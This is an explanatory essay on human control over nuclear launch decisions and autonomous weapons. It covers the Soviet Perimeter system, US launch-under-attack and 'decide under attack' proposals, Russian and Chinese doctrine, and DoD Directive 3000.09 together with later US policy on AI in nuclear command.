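A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating may lose its leaders in the first of them. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, a backup system that could launch command missiles to send the launch order directly to individual silos. A reserve command post could use it only if the leadership had already sent the preliminary command. The post also had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

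Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, never operated automatically, despite its reputation as a machine that would have destroyed the United States without any human decision. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on in a period of danger and told the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership, but the idea lacked support among the leaders. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although outsiders don't know how much freedom that person would have had.

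Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND paper on accidental war, describes in detail how an operator in a protected bunker makes the final decision in Perimeter, although it also calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders. Both accounts therefore suggest that the system could work without the leadership but still needed people. The evidence is thin, and Soviet documents from the 1980s cannot show how Russia has changed the system since.

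The person in the bunker might not have been much of a safeguard because, like the Patriot crews, they would have had almost the same inputs as the machine. Barrett describes sensors for light, radioactivity, ground shocks and air pressure, and an operator who would know little beyond the sensor readings and that the lines to headquarters were dead.

The conditions are still hard to satisfy by accident. Barrett notes that a large meteor can resemble a nuclear explosion, and that about eight a year explode with the force of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they were spread evenly over the Earth, one would explode within 50 kilometres of Moscow about every 8,000 years. The communication lines would also have to fail at about the same time, during a crisis in which the leaders had activated the system.

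A nuclear bomb from another source is a more serious problem, because it could set off the sensors and cut the lines at the same time. Barrett imagines terrorists exploding one near Moscow during a standoff with the United States. Every reading in the bunker would be accurate, but an explosion is poor evidence of who carried out the attack, so the operator might launch at a country that had done nothing.

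Some analysts nevertheless think Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This argument requires leaders to trust the system, but the system doesn't have to be automatic.

### Should a country decide before the missiles land?

The United States chose to keep the option of launching before impact, under a policy called launch under attack. Barrett distinguishes this policy from launch on warning because it requires more sensor evidence. It would still have relied entirely on sensor reports about missiles in flight, unlike the Soviet plan of the 1980s, which had a similar name but depended on explosions.

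*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the United States adopted the policy in 1979. Planners feared that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy the American missiles in their silos, along with the command posts. The American missiles had to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence took at least five minutes, which left at most 25 to detect the attack, assess it, inform the President and make a decision.

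Supporters of early launch argue that an enemy who expects to hit only empty silos has less reason to attack. According to Barrett, some Russian analysts make the same case for their own country because they doubt that enough of its forces would survive a first strike. Early launch also lets the President decide before an explosion can kill him or cut him off from the armed forces.

Falcone and colleagues answer that the original danger has shrunk. They cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. They also argue that hackers could create a false attack, and that having the option to launch early puts pressure on a President to use it before time runs out. The missiles' survival is the strongest of these points, because if most of the force would remain after an attack, waiting risks much less and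 an early launch should require stronger evidence.

They support a policy called "decide under attack", proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD. The President could order a delayed strike after receiving a warning. The armed forces would prepare, and they could carry out the order even if the President died or lost contact with them. If the warning turned out to be false, the President could cancel the strike. The President could also keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side.

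Falcone and colleagues admit that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, provoke the delayed order and then cut communications before the President could cancel it. They reply that the delay would leave time to discover the deception, and that other communication lines would still work because no missiles had landed. This reply is more reassuring about an accident than about an adversary who also planned to attack the communications.

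A broken line could therefore cause a war if the order is to strike unless somebody cancels, but not by itself if the order requires nuclear explosions first, as in the Soviet procedure. Falcone and colleagues mention further sensor evidence and confirmed impacts as possible grounds for going ahead. Impacts would be much safer, because a fault or deception that misled the first sensors could also affect the additional ones.

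Russia may have moved the other way. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig reads this as a clear reference to launch on warning. But he points out that a public doctrine may be meant to make an attacker uncertain, and that the old reasons for waiting still apply.

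China is also building a system that would let it launch its missiles before incoming missiles land. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate the decision to launch. But they note that the director of a Chinese missile research office was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. The delay from such measures can be useful when an alarm is false.

### What rules require a person?

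The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop fall between the two.

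The directive does not ban any of these. It requires all weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that the original 2012 version never required a "human in the loop". That version required senior officials to review proposed autonomous weapons unless they qualified for an exemption.

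One exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against very fast or very large attacks, if people supervise them and the targets are not human. That fits the case for the Phalanx. Cyber weapons were also exempt. This is harder to justify because an automated counter-attack can strike an innocent party and start a conflict. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

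Even a rule that a person must select the target can be hard to apply. Just Security describes drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that an aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, because the person who approved the attack relied on a report that is now out of date.

The directive was due for revision in 2026. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable". According to Just Security, the Pentagon was still working on the update in late July.

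Written policy also has limited effect if nobody checks how systems perform. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Without monitoring, the Pentagon might not notice if a system's error rate rose in new surroundings, and a response that was once justified might no longer be. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

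Nuclear weapons have a separate rule. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The framework accompanying the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI had gone further, prohibiting the use of AI to remove people from steps critical to informing the President's decision as well as carrying it out. Crowell's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* reports that the 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden one, which puts the framework's future in doubt. The act remains law, but it is a statement of policy and does not specify how officers must check a warning.

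In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom take this as a sign that both leaders saw the need for a safeguard. The affirmation was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no means of inspection. It also did not specify what information the decision-maker must have, so a decision by the operator in Perimeter's bunker, with dead telephone lines and a set of sensor readings, would have counted as human control.
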